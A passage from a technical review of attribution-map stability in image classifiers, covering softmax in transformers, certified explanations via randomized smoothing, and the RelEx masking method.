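The large learning rate made three of the five maps much less stable when the transformer used softmax, but it improved the stability of three maps when softmax was removed. This supports the explanation that normalisation prevents the improvement. But removing softmax isn't a good remedy on this evidence. Even with the large learning rate, four of the five maps from the transformer without softmax were less stable than those from the ordinary transformer with the lower rate. The benefit also depended on which activation function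 replaced softmax.

Adversarial training made most of the softmax maps slightly more stable but less informative, because they gave almost equal weight to every patch. The failure isn't universal, though. For a small softmax transformer on CIFAR-10, the large learning rate reduced the last layer's $R$ from 0.91 to 0.00. Average entropy was almost the same with both learning rates, so it doesn't explain the improvement.

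### Certified maps

All the results so far depend on the attacks that researchers tried. A certified map instead guarantees that some of its pixels keep their labels after any sufficiently small change to the image. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, produce one without changing the classifier:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image and compute an attribution map. Repeat this for 100 noisy copies.
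2. In each map, label the top $K$% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. Certify a pixel's label if the probability of getting it under the noise is above a threshold $\tau$, according to a statistical test. Otherwise, abstain.

If a pixel is in the top half for 99 of the 100 copies, the method certifies it as important. If it is there for only 60, the method makes no claim. All certified labels then stay the same for any change to the image with a Euclidean length below

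$$r = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This works because a small shift of the image can only slightly change the probability that a noisy copy gives a pixel a particular label. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the default values, the radius is $0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$. Because the method estimates the probabilities from samples, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

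A radius of 0.10 is small for a whole image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a single value can change by about 25 of 255 grey levels, but if all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image change equally, each can change by only 0.07 grey levels. The fragility tests of Ghorbani and colleagues allowed every value to change by 8 grey levels, so the total change could have a length of about 12, far outside the guarantee.

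More noise gives a larger radius but makes the individual maps less reliable. A higher threshold also increases the radius but requires more samples. At $\tau = 0.95$, the method certified almost nothing because 100 copies are too few. A pixel whose true probability is exactly 0.95 would get the same label in all 100 copies about 0.6% of the time, more than the permitted error of 0.1%.

The certified map also loses detail, because it gives the same label to the highest-scoring pixel and to one that barely reaches the top $K$%. Overlaying maps for several values of $K$ restores some of the pixels' ranking, but not their scores. The guarantee covers only the smoothed map, so the original map can still change abruptly.

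Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 photographs. At the pixel level on a ResNet-18, their certification method could certify close to 0% of pixels for most gradient-based maps. RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. Maps from the network's last spatial layer were easier to certify, but a high share of certified pixels doesn't necessarily mean a map is good. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation had the highest shares on the ResNet-18's last layer because they produced nearly constant grid patterns there.

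### Do the tests include class changes?

None of these studies properly tests whether its remedy preserves responsiveness. Bhusal and colleagues' noise test keeps the predicted class the same, and so do the attacks used to evaluate R2ET. EGAT's main comparison measures accuracy and the effect of removing pixels. EGAT's training could even make maps less responsive, because the attacks are designed to change the predicted class and the loss penalises a changed map even when the class does change.

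Mehrpanah and colleagues may have included class changes unintentionally. Their attack penalises changes in the log-probabilities with a weight of only 0.0001, so a change of length 10 lowers $R$ by just 0.001. The penalty therefore does little to preserve the predicted class. Some of the ordinary network's instability could then be a correct response to a new class, and some of the improvement could come from predictions that are harder to change.

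Anani and colleagues test class specificity by combining four photographs of different classes in a grid and measuring what share of the certified important pixels falls on the photograph of the target class. A map that ignores the class would score about 25%. RISE, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation came close to a perfect score on the ResNet-18 when only the top 10% of pixels counted as important. The plain gradient also did well at the default radius, but it had so few certified pixels that the score is little evidence about the whole map. This test doesn't alter the image to change the prediction. The guarantee requires the certified labels to stay the same even if a change within the radius flips the predicted class.

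*Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* does use images whose predicted class has changed, but rewards maps for pointing back to the original class. Its method, RelEx, leaves the classifier alone and searches for a mask $m$ that works for many noisy copies $x_i$ of the image:

$$\min_m\ -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_c(m \odot x_i) + \lambda_1 \| m \|_1$$

The first term keeps the pixels that support the target class $c$, and the second keeps the mask small. A third term penalizes support for the same class from pixels outside the mask. In the accompanying theory, a smaller mask is more stable but explains the prediction less accurately. On adversarial images, the masks recovered the original class much more often than earlier methods did. That could help correct the network's mistake, but a mask for the original class doesn't show which pixels caused the new prediction.
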